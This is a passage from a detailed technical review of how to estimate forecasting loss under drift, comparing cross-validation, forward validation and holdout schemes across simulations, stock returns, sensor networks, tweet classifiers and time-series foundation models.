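| Prequential, one observation at a time | 0 rows | 10.0 | −23% |
| Prequential, blocks of 280 rows | 140 rows | 10.7 | −18% |
| Holdout on the last 840 visible rows | 420 rows | 12.1 | −7% |

Smaller training sets raise all three estimates, and the one-observation form needs the largest increase to reach the measured later loss. This would explain why its estimates were too low while those of the block forms and the holdout were too high. But the 2019 version of the study used the same design and found the one-observation forms too high, so the effect must depend on how much the chosen series drift. Researchers could check the explanation by also refitting the final model after every hidden row, which should remove most of the under-estimate if the explanation is right.

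### Matching the test to the updating schedule

An estimate is right only for the updating schedule it imitates. Dawid notes in his slides that a forecasting system based on estimated parameters has to re-estimate them with each new observation. Many forecasters don't re-estimate that often, so they need a different test.

| How the forecaster will use the model | Matching test |
|---|---|
| Refit after every observation | Prequential, one observation at a time |
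| Refit every quarter on all past data | Growing window, with test blocks of one quarter |
| Refit every quarter on the last two years | Sliding two-year window, with test blocks of one quarter |
| Fit once and use for a year | Year-long test periods, starting from several origins |

Some recent studies describe their refitting schedules in enough detail to show what their results apply to. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), which studies sentiment and market volatility, refits its models only once before each of five test blocks, although the inputs change daily. For Apple shares, the first block runs from June 2002 to July 2006, so the model is four years old by the end. The average loss over that block is a fair estimate for someone who refits every four years, but it may be too high for someone who refits every night.

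Some comparisons also refit different models on different schedules. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) compares six models of Canadian unemployment and inflation over a test period that includes the pandemic and the surge in inflation that followed. It refits the tree-based models every month but the recurrent neural networks only every three months, because the networks take longer to train. Any difference in loss between the two groups therefore reflects both the type of model and the age of its parameters. This is the right comparison for an institution that would refit the models on the same schedules, but it doesn't show which type would forecast better if all the models were refitted equally often.

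The retraining schedule doesn't always matter much. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten global models, which are trained on many series at once, on two retail datasets. One has 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart, each for one product in one store, and the other has weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Over a one-year test period, the schedules ranged from weekly retraining to none. For all but one of the models, the point forecast loss hardly depended on the schedule, and any increase was less than 5% even with no retraining. On the weekly data, retraining less often even improved the forecasts.

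Zanotti attributes this to stable demand, with no strong trends or drift in either data set. When demand is this stable, testing with the wrong retraining schedule would probably distort a loss estimate by a few per cent at most. Forecasts of the range of likely sales were more sensitive to the schedule. On the Walmart data, their loss rose steadily for every model as retraining became less frequent. Matching the schedule therefore matters more for setting safety stocks than for forecasting a single expected figure.

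### Growing or sliding training windows

If a growing and a sliding window both start with 40% of the series and test on the rest in many small blocks, the growing window trains on 70% of the series on average, while the sliding window always trains on 40%. Li notes that the sliding window therefore gives a higher loss on a stationary series but protects against drift, a benefit that calculations based on stationarity can't measure.

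How much a sliding window over-estimates the loss depends heavily on its length. In the autoregression example with 200 rows, a 20-row window gives an estimate 22% too high, but an 80-row window gives one only 4% too high. Growing blocks ranked ahead of sliding blocks on the real series of the 2020 comparison, partly because of the study's design. The sliding windows held only a tenth of the visible rows, but the study always refitted the final model on all of them, so the sliding scheme estimated the loss of a different model from the final one.

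If the final model also trains on a fixed number of recent rows, the sliding window is the better match because every tested model has as much training data as the final one. On a stationary series, this removes the over-estimate caused by small training sets.

Some forecasters choose the length of the training window from the data. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) proposes comparing each candidate window with all shorter ones and training on the longest window that shows no significant shift. The window can grow in calm periods and shrink after a change. To estimate the loss of this procedure, the forecaster should rerun the selection rule at every origin, using only the data available then. Choosing the window once from the full series would leak information about later changes into earlier tests.

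### What a gap costs

A gap between training and test data serves a narrower purpose in prequential estimation than in cross-validation. The last training row is often similar to the first test row, but the forecaster will have the same advantage in real use, so the estimate doesn't need to remove it. A gap is necessary only when the forecaster wouldn't yet know some outcomes, because the forecasts reach several steps ahead or the data arrive late. If a shop receives its sales figures a week late, the gap should be a week long.

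Such a gap removes little training data if the forecasts are short-range. *Information Flow and Market Risk* leaves out one row before each test block for its one-day forecasts, which reduces the first training set from 317 rows to 316.

Leaving out a whole block has greater drawbacks. In the autoregression example with ten blocks of 20 rows, it cuts the number of tested rows from 180 to 160 and raises the over-estimate from 5.2% to 5.8%. It also makes every tested model 20 rows older than the one the forecaster would use, which can increase the estimate much further on a series with drift.

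## How much drift makes cross-validation misleading

Measuring how much drift makes cross-validation misleading requires series with a known amount of drift. Cerqueira and colleagues could only sort their real series into two groups with a statistical test, so Schnaubelt generated artificial series and set the drift himself.

### Series with a controlled amount of drift

Each series is an autoregression with one to five lags and randomly drawn coefficients. It has 10,000 values, the last 2,000 of them hidden. One feature of the process changes over the series while the others stay fixed:

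- the mean jumps about 100 times or follows a random walk;
- the lag coefficients fade by 10%, follow a wave, jump or follow a random walk;
- the variance of the random shocks falls by 99% or jumps.

Schnaubelt also included a stationary autoregression and pure noise, and generated 1,000 series from each process. The three models were a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network, each with the last five values of the series as inputs.

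He compared eight schemes: holdouts on the last 10% and the last 30% of the visible data, ten-fold cross-validation in shuffled, blocked and hv-blocked forms, and three forward schemes with ten splits each. The forward schemes used a growing window, a sliding window and a rolling origin, in which each test set runs to the end of the visible data. Each forward scheme first trained on 40% of the visible rows.

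The loss is the share of variance that the model leaves unexplained. It is the model's squared errors divided by the squared errors of a forecast that always equals the average of the test data. If a model's loss is 70% and an estimator returns 67%, the signed error is −3 percentage points.

### Without drift, the number of test rows decides

On the stationary autoregression, shuffled cross-validation estimated the linear model's loss with the lowest mean squared error, and the number of test rows explains the whole ranking of schemes. If chance is the only source of error, the mean squared error should be proportional to 1/m + 1/2,000, where m is the number of rows a scheme tests on and 2,000 is the number of hidden rows. The table gives errors relative to shuffled cross-validation.

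| Scheme | Rows tested | Expected from the count | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | 8,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 8,000 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Growing window | 4,800 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Sliding window | 4,800 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Rolling origin | 4,800, the last ones counted most | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| Holdout, last 30% | 2,400 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| Holdout, last 10% | 800 | 2.80 | 2.81 |

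Shuffled cross-validation's estimates typically missed by 1.8 percentage points, the growing window's by 1.9 and the 10% holdout's by 3.0. Four fifths of shuffled cross-validation's error came from chance in the hidden rows, which no estimator could have avoided.

The random forest gave nearly the same ranking, except that the sliding window did much worse, with almost twice the error of shuffled cross-validation. This is probably because a forest gains more from extra training data than a linear regression does.

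### Results for each kind of drift

The table shows the mean squared error of the estimates for the linear model, multiplied by 100. It leaves out the hv-blocked form, whose figures differ from those of the blocked form by less than 0.003. As expected, the gap of five rows barely changed the error caused by drift.

| What changes | Shuffled | Blocked | Growing window | Sliding window | Rolling origin | Holdout, 30% | Holdout, 10% |
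|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| Coefficients, 10% fade | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.119 |
| Coefficients, jumps | 1.792 | 1.620 | 1.257 | 1.256 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.727 |
| Coefficients, random walk | 2.605 | 2.241 | 1.581 | 1.616 | 1.196 | 1.433 | 0.944 |
| Coefficients, wave | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.339 | 0.428 | 0.487 |
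| Mean, jumps | 2.603 | 1.131 | 1.099 | 1.114 | 1.525 | 1.638 | 1.090 |
| Mean, random walk | 2.302 | 0.972 | 0.933 | 0.927 | 1.349 | 1.644 | 0.980 |
| Shock variance, 99% fall | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.111 |
| Shock variance, jumps | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.126 |

Fading the coefficients by only 10% was enough to reverse the ranking found on stationary series. The typical miss rose from 1.8 to 4.4 percentage points for shuffled cross-validation and from 2.0 to 2.9 for the rolling origin. When the coefficients jumped or followed a random walk, the 10% holdout, which was the worst scheme on stationary series, became the best.

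Cross-validation kept its lead when the coefficients followed a wave. The most recent block probably covers only one phase of the wave, which has passed by the time the hidden data begin, while tests on the whole history average over most phases.

Blocked cross-validation also had the lowest error when the shock variance fell by 99%, but this result depends on the loss. Schnaubelt's loss is divided by the variance of the test data, which cancels a change in the size of the shocks. With RMSE, shuffled cross-validation would have over-estimated the loss about fourfold, because the shocks were so much larger in the early data, while the 10% holdout would have over-estimated it by only about 36%. A forecaster who needs the loss in units such as loaves or megawatts therefore shouldn't rely on these two rows of the table.

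For the linear model, the eight schemes' average ranks across all the drifting processes ranged only from 4.2 for the rolling origin to 5.2 for shuffled cross-validation. With 9,000 series, such differences are statistically clear, but on individual series a scheme with a worse average rank often came closer to the true out-of-sample loss.

### The direction of the errors

The next table gives the average signed error for the linear model in percentage points of variance. A negative figure means the estimate was too low.

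| What changes | Shuffled | Blocked | Growing window | Rolling origin | Holdout, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.38 | +0.07 | +0.24 |
| Coefficients, 10% fade | −3.19 | −2.95 | −1.78 | −1.47 | −0.82 |
| Coefficients, jumps | −1.93 | +0.07 | +0.35 | −0.28 | +0.24 |
| Coefficients, wave | −0.71 | +0.09 | +0.43 | −0.23 | +0.22 |
| Mean, jumps | −10.22 | −2.77 | −1.10 | −0.04 | −0.74 |
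| Shock variance, 99% fall | −0.24 | −0.10 | +0.13 | −0.15 | +0.13 |

All the schemes over-estimated the loss on the stationary process and under-estimated it when the coefficients shrank over time. As the coefficients shrink, each value depends less on earlier ones, so the hidden data are harder to forecast than any of the visible data.

Schnaubelt attributes the over-estimates on the stationary process to smaller training sets. But with thousands of rows and five lags, the learning curve implies an over-estimate of only about 0.03 points for the growing window, less than a tenth of the measured 0.38. The loss is a likelier cause because it measures squared error as a share of the test data's variance. A short stretch of a correlated series varies less around its own average than a long one, so the same squared errors produce a higher loss. The growing window's test blocks have 480 rows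 each, compared with 2,000 in the hidden data.

Division by the variance probably also explains the largest figure in the table, the −10.22 for shuffled cross-validation when the mean jumps. The linear regression has six coefficients and at least 7,200 training rows, so it barely changes with which rows are left out, and leakage can hardly help it. But shuffled test rows come from the whole history and include every level the mean has had, which raises their variance.

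Suppose a series has a mean of 0 in its first half and 1 in its second, with a variance of 1 within each half. Test rows scattered across the series have a variance of 1.25, while a block within either half has a variance of 1. If the mean squared error is 1.1 in both cases, the unexplained share of the variance is 88% for the scattered rows and 110% for the block, although the forecasts are equally good.

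A parallel experiment supports this explanation. When the models predicted only whether the series would rise or fall, and the loss was the share of wrong predictions, the mean squared error for a jumping mean was 0.040 with shuffled cross-validation and 0.037 with blocked cross-validation. Schnaubelt thinks this suggests that drift affects a yes-or-no target less. Either way, the −10.22 doesn't show how much shuffled cross-validation would understate an RMSE.

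When the mean jumped, the rolling origin's average error was only −0.04 points, but its mean squared error was 1.525, against 1.131 for blocked cross-validation. Its estimates were too high on some series and too low on others by similar amounts. The average over 1,000 series is uncertain by about 0.4 points, so the −0.04 doesn't prove that the scheme is unbiased.

### What the variance figures include

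Schnaubelt splits each mean squared error into squared bias and variance, and in most cases the variance is far larger. For shuffled cross-validation, squared bias is 1.16 times the variance when the coefficients fade steadily, about two thirds of it when the mean changes, and below 5% of it for the other processes in his breakdown.

He defines the variance as the spread of the estimates around their own average, but the published figures add up to the mean squared error only if the variance is the spread of the signed error, the estimate minus the measured later loss. The spread of the estimates would also have to be much larger than the published variance, because each series comes from a different autoregression and some are far easier to forecast than others. The published variance therefore includes chance variation in the hidden data, which accounts for most of it when nothing drifts.

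The variance also includes errors due to drift when their direction differs between series. If the coefficients jump at random, the hidden data are sometimes easier to forecast than the visible data and sometimes harder, so the errors cancel in the average and appear as variance. A small bias in this table therefore doesn't show that drift did little harm. For shuffled cross-validation, the variance was 0.031 on the stationary process and 1.756 with jumping coefficients.

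### A formula for the effect of drift

To interpret these results, Schnaubelt derived an approximate formula for an autoregression with one lag, whose coefficient φ changes slowly. It gives the share of variance that the model explains:

explained share ≈ φ_test² − (φ_test − φ_train + c)² − (1 − φ_train²)/n

φ_test is the coefficient at test time, φ_train is the coefficient in the middle of the training period, n is the number of training rows, and c is a small correction for changes within the training period. The first term is the share that a perfectly fitted model would explain. The second is the penalty for fitting the model to a process that has since changed, and the third is the penalty for limited training data.

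Suppose φ declines from 0.5 to 0.45 over 10,000 values and c is negligible. The table compares the signed errors that the formula implies with the simulated ones, which come from series with up to five lags and larger or smaller coefficients.

| Scheme | Middle of the test rows, as a share of the series | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | 40% | −2.4 | −3.2 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 40% | −2.4 | −3.0 |
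| Growing window | 56% | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Holdout, 30% | 68% | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Holdout, 10% | 76% | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The under-estimate shrinks as the test rows get closer to the middle of the hidden rows, which is 90% of the way through the series. Nearly all of cross-validation's 2.4-point under-estimate comes from the first term, because the series was easier to forecast in the past. The penalty for an outdated model contributes about 0.05 points, and the penalty for limited data contributes much less.

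Schnaubelt attributes the advantage of forward validation to the shorter distance between training and test rows. In this example that distance hardly matters, and the advantage comes from testing on later data.

### How strong the drift has to be

In another experiment, Schnaubelt varied how much the coefficients faded, from 0% to 30%, again on series of 10,000 values. The linear model's results fell into three ranges.

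| Total fade over the series | Schemes with the lowest mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Below about 6% | All except the holdout, with similar errors |
| About 6% to 18% | Growing window and rolling origin |
| Above about 18% | Holdout on the last 10% |

When the models predicted only the direction of change, the first turning point was at about 15% instead of 6%.

These thresholds hold for one series length. He then fixed the fade at 10% and varied the length from 250 to 50,000 values. Below about 2,000 values, cross-validation had the lowest errors, especially in its blocked form. On the longest series, the 10% holdout was best.

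The series drift by the same total amount whatever their length, so the error from drift stays about the same as they get longer, while the error from chance shrinks. Schnaubelt attributes cross-validation's better performance on short series to the formula's third term, which penalises small training sets. But for a linear model on 2,000 values, that penalty raises the growing window's estimate by only about 0.15 points, while chance moves it by about 4. The number of test rows is therefore the more likely reason.

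This reasoning also gives a rough way to adjust the thresholds for other series lengths. The squared error from drift grows with the square of the fade, and the squared error from chance is inversely proportional to the length. Each turning point should therefore be inversely proportional to the square root of the length, so a series with 2,500 values would have turning points at about 12% and 36%. If the rule still holds for 200 monthly values, cross-validation would remain competitive until the coefficients had faded by about 40%, which is consistent with the good results of Bergmeir and colleagues on short series.

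A forecaster can seldom apply the thresholds directly, because the fade is hard to measure. A 6% fade lowers a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.47. The standard error of such a coefficient estimated from 1,000 values is about 0.03, so even comparing estimates from the first and last thousand values would probably not reveal the change.

### Stock returns

To check the results on real data, Schnaubelt used the daily returns of all companies in the S&P 500 between January 1990 and October 2015. For each of 1,000 repetitions, he drew a period of about five years and 250 companies at random. He trained a single model on all 250 companies to predict whether a share would beat the median return that day. Its inputs were the share's returns over 31 past periods of one to 240 days.

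Every scheme under-estimated the share of wrong predictions, on average. The table gives the signed errors in percentage points.

| Model | Shuffled | Blocked | Growing window | Rolling origin | Holdout, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Random forest | −0.89 | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Neural network | −0.43 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.15 |

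An error of 0.89 points is large for this task because models of this kind are typically right about 54% of the time, four points better than a coin toss. Shuffled cross-validation therefore overstated the forest's advantage by roughly a fifth. The rolling origin had the lowest mean squared error for all three models because its bias was nearly as small as the holdout's and its estimates varied less.

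Drift may not be the only cause. If the shuffling was by row rather than by day, the training data included other companies on the same day as the test rows. Companies in the same industry tend to rise and fall together, and a random forest is good at finding similar rows. Blocked cross-validation, which prevents most of this, cut the forest's error by more than half. The remaining gap between blocked cross-validation and the rolling origin, about 0.25 points, is a better measure of the effect of drift.

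The 1,000 repetitions also provide less evidence than they seem to. Only about five non-overlapping five-year periods fit between 1990 and 2015, so the repetitions reuse the same market events many times.

Leakage alone can produce a similar gap. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) compared four ways of validating one tree-based model. Shuffled ten-fold cross-validation gave a normalised RMSE of 11.02%, compared with 11.69% for a chronological holdout, 11.63% for a rolling origin with monthly retraining, and 11.61% for cross-validation that kept whole days together.

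Cross-validation that keeps days together also trains on later data, so if drift had caused the gap, its estimate should have been as low as that of shuffled cross-validation. The gap was much smaller when the model used only weather inputs, without the lagged and daily values that neighbouring hours share. On this data set, keeping days together was enough to correct cross-validation.

### Whether the change lasts

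The wave and the steady fade gave opposite rankings in the simulation, although both changed the same coefficients. Recent work on drift has found a similar contrast in real data. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, studied prequential estimation with a sliding training window. The usual estimate gives every test period, or fold, equal weight, so a test from 30 years ago counts as much as last year's. A weighted estimate gives recent folds more influence:

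estimate = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + w_K × loss_K, where the weights add up to 1

Baranovski proves separate limits on how far a fold's expected loss can fall below and rise above the later loss of an ideally trained model. The limit on under-estimates depends only on drift, because limited training data can only make a fold's model worse. The limit on over-estimates depends on both drift and limited training data. The proofs assume independent observations, so they leave out leakage. They also rely on worst cases, and the terms for chance alone are about 200 times as large as the errors in the applications, so the limits indicate the direction of the error but not its size.

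Putting more weight on recent folds reduces the drift terms but raises the chance term. Putting all the weight on the last fold, which amounts to a holdout, makes the chance term √K times as large as with equal weights. More observations per period reduce the chance term but not the drift terms, so they strengthen the case for weighting recent folds more heavily.

Two data sets show when this helps. In both, Baranovski compared single-input models, chose the one with the lowest estimated loss, and measured how much higher its loss was in the next period than the best model's.

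| | US hourly earnings, 1975–2025 | US flight delays, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a period | One year | One month |
| How the best input changed | From sex to education in 1983, permanently | Usually departure hour, with others briefly ahead |
| Best weights with 2,000 observations per period | Last fold only | Equal |
| Effect of the other extreme | Equal weights took until 1990 to switch to education | The last fold followed changes that soon reversed |

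Even on the earnings data, the last fold was too noisy with 100 or fewer workers a year, and it did three to four times worse than a compromise that halves a fold's weight for every five periods of age. The compromise was never the worst of the three options on either data set, but it wasn't always close to the best. With 250 flights a month, its excess loss was 2.4 times that of the weights that were best in hindsight.

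### Choosing how far back to test

No fixed rule suits every kind of drift, so other researchers use the data to choose the test window. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* gives one rule for doing this. If the process changed once, 40 periods ago, the rule's error has the same order as the error of an average over exactly the last 40 periods, even though the forecaster doesn't know when the change happened.

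In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the returns of 17 US industry portfolios. They compared candidate models in pairs and chose a separate test window for each pair. From 1990 to 2016, the models they selected explained 4.9% of the variation in returns, 14% more than models selected with the best fixed window and more than twice as much as models selected by testing only on recent data.

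The gain over cross-validation was large in the 2001 recession, when the selected models explained 12.5% of the variation and those chosen by cross-validation explained 7.1%. A long fixed window explained 11.7%, so most of the gain came from avoiding a bad choice of window.

These figures measure the quality of the chosen model, not the accuracy of a loss estimate. Capponi and colleagues point out that the loss itself is harder to estimate under drift. If a crisis doubles the errors of two models, both loss estimates will be far off, but the comparison between the models may barely change.

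Validating on the latest data can also make forecasts worse if the forecaster doesn't refit the model afterwards. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, trained neural networks on tables of dated records, such as house sales, and used a validation set to decide when to stop training. A random validation set led to better but less stable forecasts of later data than a set made up of the latest records. The random set left most of the latest records, which were the most similar to the future, for training. A time-ordered split that shortened the delay between training and test data, and made the validation set more like the test data, did about as well as the random one and was more stable. Refitting on all the visible data after validation, as in the comparisons of loss estimates, lets the final model train on the latest records.

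## Whether the findings hold beyond single series

Most of these comparisons fitted each model to a single series. Many forecasters now fit one global model to a whole collection of series, such as the sales of every product in a retail chain. Others forecast data from many places at once, or predict a category instead of a number.

### Splitting by series as well as by time

Suppose a retail chain has monthly sales of 100 products and wants forecasts for the next 12 months. A time-wise scheme trains the model on all 100 products up to a year ago and tests it on their last 12 months of sales. A series-wise scheme trains it on 70 products up to a year ago and tests it on the last 12 months of the other 30. The model uses the earlier sales of those 30 products as inputs, but its parameters were not fitted to them.

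The time-wise estimate shows how well the model forecasts products in its training data, and the series-wise estimate shows how well it forecasts products that are not. Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) compared one time-wise scheme with six series-wise ones.

| Series-wise scheme | Share of series used for training | Share used for testing | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 70% | 30% | 1 |
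| Repeated holdout | 70% | 30% | 5 |
| Monte Carlo | 50% | 20% | 5 |
| Bootstrap | about 63%, some of them counted more than once | about 37% | 1 |
| Repeated bootstrap | about 63%, some of them counted more than once | about 37% | 5 |
| Five-fold | 80% | 20% | 5 |

The 11 data sets contain 5,776 series and about 1.5 million observations. The smallest has eight exchange rate series, and the largest has 1,428 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. The models forecast 4 quarters, 12 months or 14 days ahead. Cerqueira and colleagues trained ten neural network architectures on each data set, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each architecture, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

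The main design keeps 30% of the series out of the visible data, so the final model trains on the other 70%, but its later loss is measured on all of them. Neither kind of estimate matches this mixture, because time-wise tests use only series the model has trained on and series-wise tests use only new ones. A forecaster who expects 30% of series to be new could give the time-wise estimate a weight of 70% and the series-wise estimate 30%, but the study didn't try this.

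### Size and direction of the errors

The loss is MASE, scaled by one divisor for the whole collection. The table gives the average absolute error of each scheme's estimates and how often those estimates were below the loss measured on later data.

| Scheme | Absolute error, 30% of series new | Too low | Absolute error, no new series | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-wise | 0.109 | 32.4% | 0.092 | 30.6% |
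| Bootstrap | 0.120 | 31.5% | 0.119 | 30.6% |
| Five-fold | 0.124 | 25.8% | 0.108 | 25.5% |
| Repeated bootstrap | 0.126 | 25.5% | 14.321 | 24.2% |
| Repeated holdout | 0.132 | 26.1% | 0.105 | 26.1% |
| Monte Carlo | 0.140 | 26.7% | 0.127 | 25.2% |
| Holdout | 0.141 | 37.3% | 0.109 | 42.4% |

The time-wise scheme had the smallest absolute error in both designs. The models it chose had an average MASE of about 0.88, so an error of 0.109 is roughly an eighth of a typical loss. Forward validation in time did well on single series and also gives the closest estimates for global models. But Cerqueira and colleagues seem to have used only one time-wise split, so the result doesn't show whether several origins would do better.

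Every scheme over-estimated the loss more often than not. This is expected for the series-wise schemes, which train on fewer series than the final model does and test only on series they did not train on. About two thirds of the time-wise scheme's estimates were also too high, even though it tests only on series it trained on, which should make its estimates too low when 30% of the hidden series are new.

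Chance in the hidden period is a possible reason. All ten architectures forecast the same hidden stretch of a data set, so if it is calm, all ten estimates are likely to be too high. The percentages come from 330 combinations of data set, architecture and seed, and the gap between 32.4% and 25.8% amounts to about 22 of them. But the 330 combinations cover only 11 hidden periods, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems.

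The single holdout and the single bootstrap under-estimated the loss more often than their repeated versions, although they trained on the same share of series. This may be because the loss uses one divisor for the whole collection, so a few series with large values can dominate the average. A single random draw often misses those series and gives a low estimate, and occasionally includes several and gives a very high one. Averaging five draws makes low estimates less common.

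The figure of 14.321 for repeated bootstrap is about a hundred times as large as the others. Cerqueira and colleagues don't explain it, but a single estimate that was off by about 4,700 would be enough to produce it, and one failed training run could cause such an error. Repeated bootstrap under-estimated the loss less often than any other scheme, and the models it selected forecast about as well as those selected by other schemes, so the figure is a poor guide to its usual accuracy.

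### Which models the schemes chose

Each scheme also chose one of the ten architectures for each data set. When the hidden data contained new series, the time-wise scheme chose the best architecture in 27% of cases and the series-wise schemes in 15% to 36%, compared with 10% for a random choice. Each scheme made only 33 choices, so the most accurate scheme, the series-wise holdout, was right only three more times than the time-wise scheme (12 against nine). With one of the three seeds, the time-wise scheme was right most often.

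The chosen models had an average MASE of 0.883 with the time-wise scheme and 0.857 to 0.877 with the series-wise schemes. So the scheme with the closest estimates led to the worst forecasts, though not by much. Most of the gap comes from one data set of 21 weather series, where the time-wise choice had a MASE of 1.115 and the series-wise choices had 0.920 to 0.976. Without that data set, the time-wise average is 0.859 and the series-wise averages run from 0.850 to 0.870.

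The ranking reversed when the visible data included every series. The time-wise scheme then led to the best forecasts, with an average MASE of 0.849 against 0.859 to 0.871. The models it chose were on average 0.012 worse than the best one, compared with 0.019 to 0.025 for the series-wise schemes. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore recommend series-wise schemes for choosing a model when new series will keep appearing, and the time-wise scheme when the set of series is fixed.

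### Data from many places

Series from a network of sensors are related in space as well as in time. If a shuffled test row holds the pollution at one station at noon, the training data probably include readings from the same station at one o'clock and from a nearby station at noon, either of which can leak the outcome.

*Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data* (Oliveira, Torgo and Santos Costa, 2018) tested loss estimators on 96 artificial data sets and 17 real ones. The artificial data came from stationary processes on grids of 64 or 400 locations. The real data covered air pollution, climate and soil, measured at 20 to 900 locations. Oliveira and colleagues held out the last 20% of the time points and forecast them with a linear regression and a random forest.

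Shuffled cross-validation under-estimated the loss in more than 75% of the real cases, even when the researchers removed training rows from nearby locations. Folds made of whole locations, or of whole time points in random order, also tended to under-estimate it, because each blocks only one of the two routes for leakage. Forward schemes and folds made of unbroken stretches of time were less prone to this.

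The next table shows how five forms of cross-validation ranked on the real data. Each number is a form's average rank by absolute error among nine forms, and lower is better.

| What a fold contains | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 4.35 | 6.59 |
| Random time points, all locations | 4.82 | 5.47 |
| Random locations, all time points | 4.53 | 5.00 |
| A stretch of time, all locations | 5.29 | 4.00 |
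| A stretch of time, some locations | 3.94 | 4.41 |

Shuffled cross-validation ranked second of the nine forms for the linear regression and last for the random forest. Leakage would produce this pattern, since it helps flexible models more than linear ones. But the differences were not statistically significant, and six of the 17 real data sets came from the same sensors in Beijing.

The holdout was sensitive to the size of its test set. On the artificial data, a holdout on the last 20% of the visible time points had an average rank of about 4 among eight forward schemes. A holdout on the last 6% had an average rank of about 6, the worst of the eight, for both models. In the shorter artificial series, 6% of the visible data is only seven or eight time points.

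Repeated holdout was the best scheme for non-stationary series in the 174-series study, but here it was among the schemes with the most severe errors. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that it was at a disadvantage because it trained on about half of the visible data and tested on 6% or 7% at a time.

The advantage of blocking looked smaller in a 2021 extension of the study, which added more artificial data and two more models. In the extension, shuffled cross-validation under-estimated the loss in just over 55% of the real cases. It had the best average rank for absolute error on the real data, but also the highest share of large under-estimates. A forecaster who wants a close estimate on average might use shuffled cross-validation, while one who needs to avoid large under-estimates would do better with blocks or a forward scheme.

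### Classifying tweets over time

Time order also matters in classification tasks whose rows aren't consecutive values of a series. Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018), in *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, used 1.44 million tweets in 13 languages, which native speakers had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. They trained a support vector machine to predict the label from the words in a tweet.

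For each language, the researchers trained the classifier on the first 10,000 tweets and tested it on the next 10,000, then trained it on the first 20,000 and tested it on the next 10,000, and so on. This gave 138 pairs of visible and hidden data. The main performance measure, Krippendorff's Alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The second, F1, combines the share of negative and positive tweets that the classifier finds with the share of its negative and positive labels that are correct.

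Both are scores, so an estimate that is too high is optimistic. The table treats one minus the score as the loss, so a negative error means the loss is under-estimated, as elsewhere. The figures are medians over the 13 languages.

| Estimator | Signed error, Alpha | Signed error, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ten-fold cross-validation | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| Blocked ten-fold cross-validation | −0.013 | −0.016 |
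| Blocked, with similar shares of each label in every fold | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| Forward, 90% training, 20 tests | +0.020 | +0.013 |
| Forward, 90% training, 10 tests | +0.023 | +0.009 |
| Forward, two thirds training, 10 tests | +0.031 | +0.013 |

Cross-validation under-estimated the loss and the forward schemes over-estimated it. Mozetič and colleagues found that blocked cross-validation had significantly smaller absolute errors than shuffled cross-validation. They found no significant difference between the best blocked form and the best forward scheme, so the choice between those two depends on whether under-estimating or over-estimating the loss is less harmful.

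The over-estimates are consistent with the learning curve for English, in which the classifier's Alpha on hidden tweets rose from 0.41 after training on 10,000 tweets to 0.54 after 70,000.

Shuffled cross-validation was far too optimistic for Albanian, typically overestimating Alpha by 0.206 when the actual scores were mostly about 0.1. Poor human labels for Albanian may have contributed. Blocked cross-validation overestimated Alpha by at most 0.052, and the forward schemes were almost exactly right.

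Drift was the main problem for the Portuguese tweets, whose topic changed sharply. The classifier's Alpha fell from 0.43 on one hidden set to 0.18 on the next, then recovered to 0.47 by the last. All six estimators, including shuffled cross-validation, typically under-estimated its performance on these tweets, probably because most of the hidden sets came after the change and were easier than the earlier data that included it.

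Mozetič and colleagues didn't remove retweets and replies, so almost the same text can appear on both sides of a split. Some retweets and replies in the later, hidden data also nearly repeat text from the visible data, so the loss measured on the hidden data may itself be too low.

### Models trained before the forecaster splits the data

A time-series foundation model is a neural network that a developer trains once on a large public collection of series and others apply to new series without further fitting. Any of the estimators can fail for such a model, because the developer may already have trained it on the data that the forecaster holds out, such as the last year of a series.

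Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, identified 401 data sets used with 22 time series foundation models. Only 6% of the data sets had never been part of any model's training data.

They also summarise an earlier experiment on Moirai, a model from 2024, which compared the original with a version retrained without the test data. The original's average percentage error was 8 points lower on short horizons, 15 points lower on medium horizons and 29 points lower on long horizons. Its advantage was 4 points for the smallest model size and 34 for the largest. These averages are uncertain because the published table repeats six pairs of figures under two data sets, which looks like a copying error. The original and retrained models also differ in the rest of their training data.

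Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect for Chronos, another of these models. They compared rain gauges whose records are in Chronos's published training files with neighbouring gauges whose records aren't, over the same years. The loss they used is higher when the model gives less probability to the rainfall that occurred.

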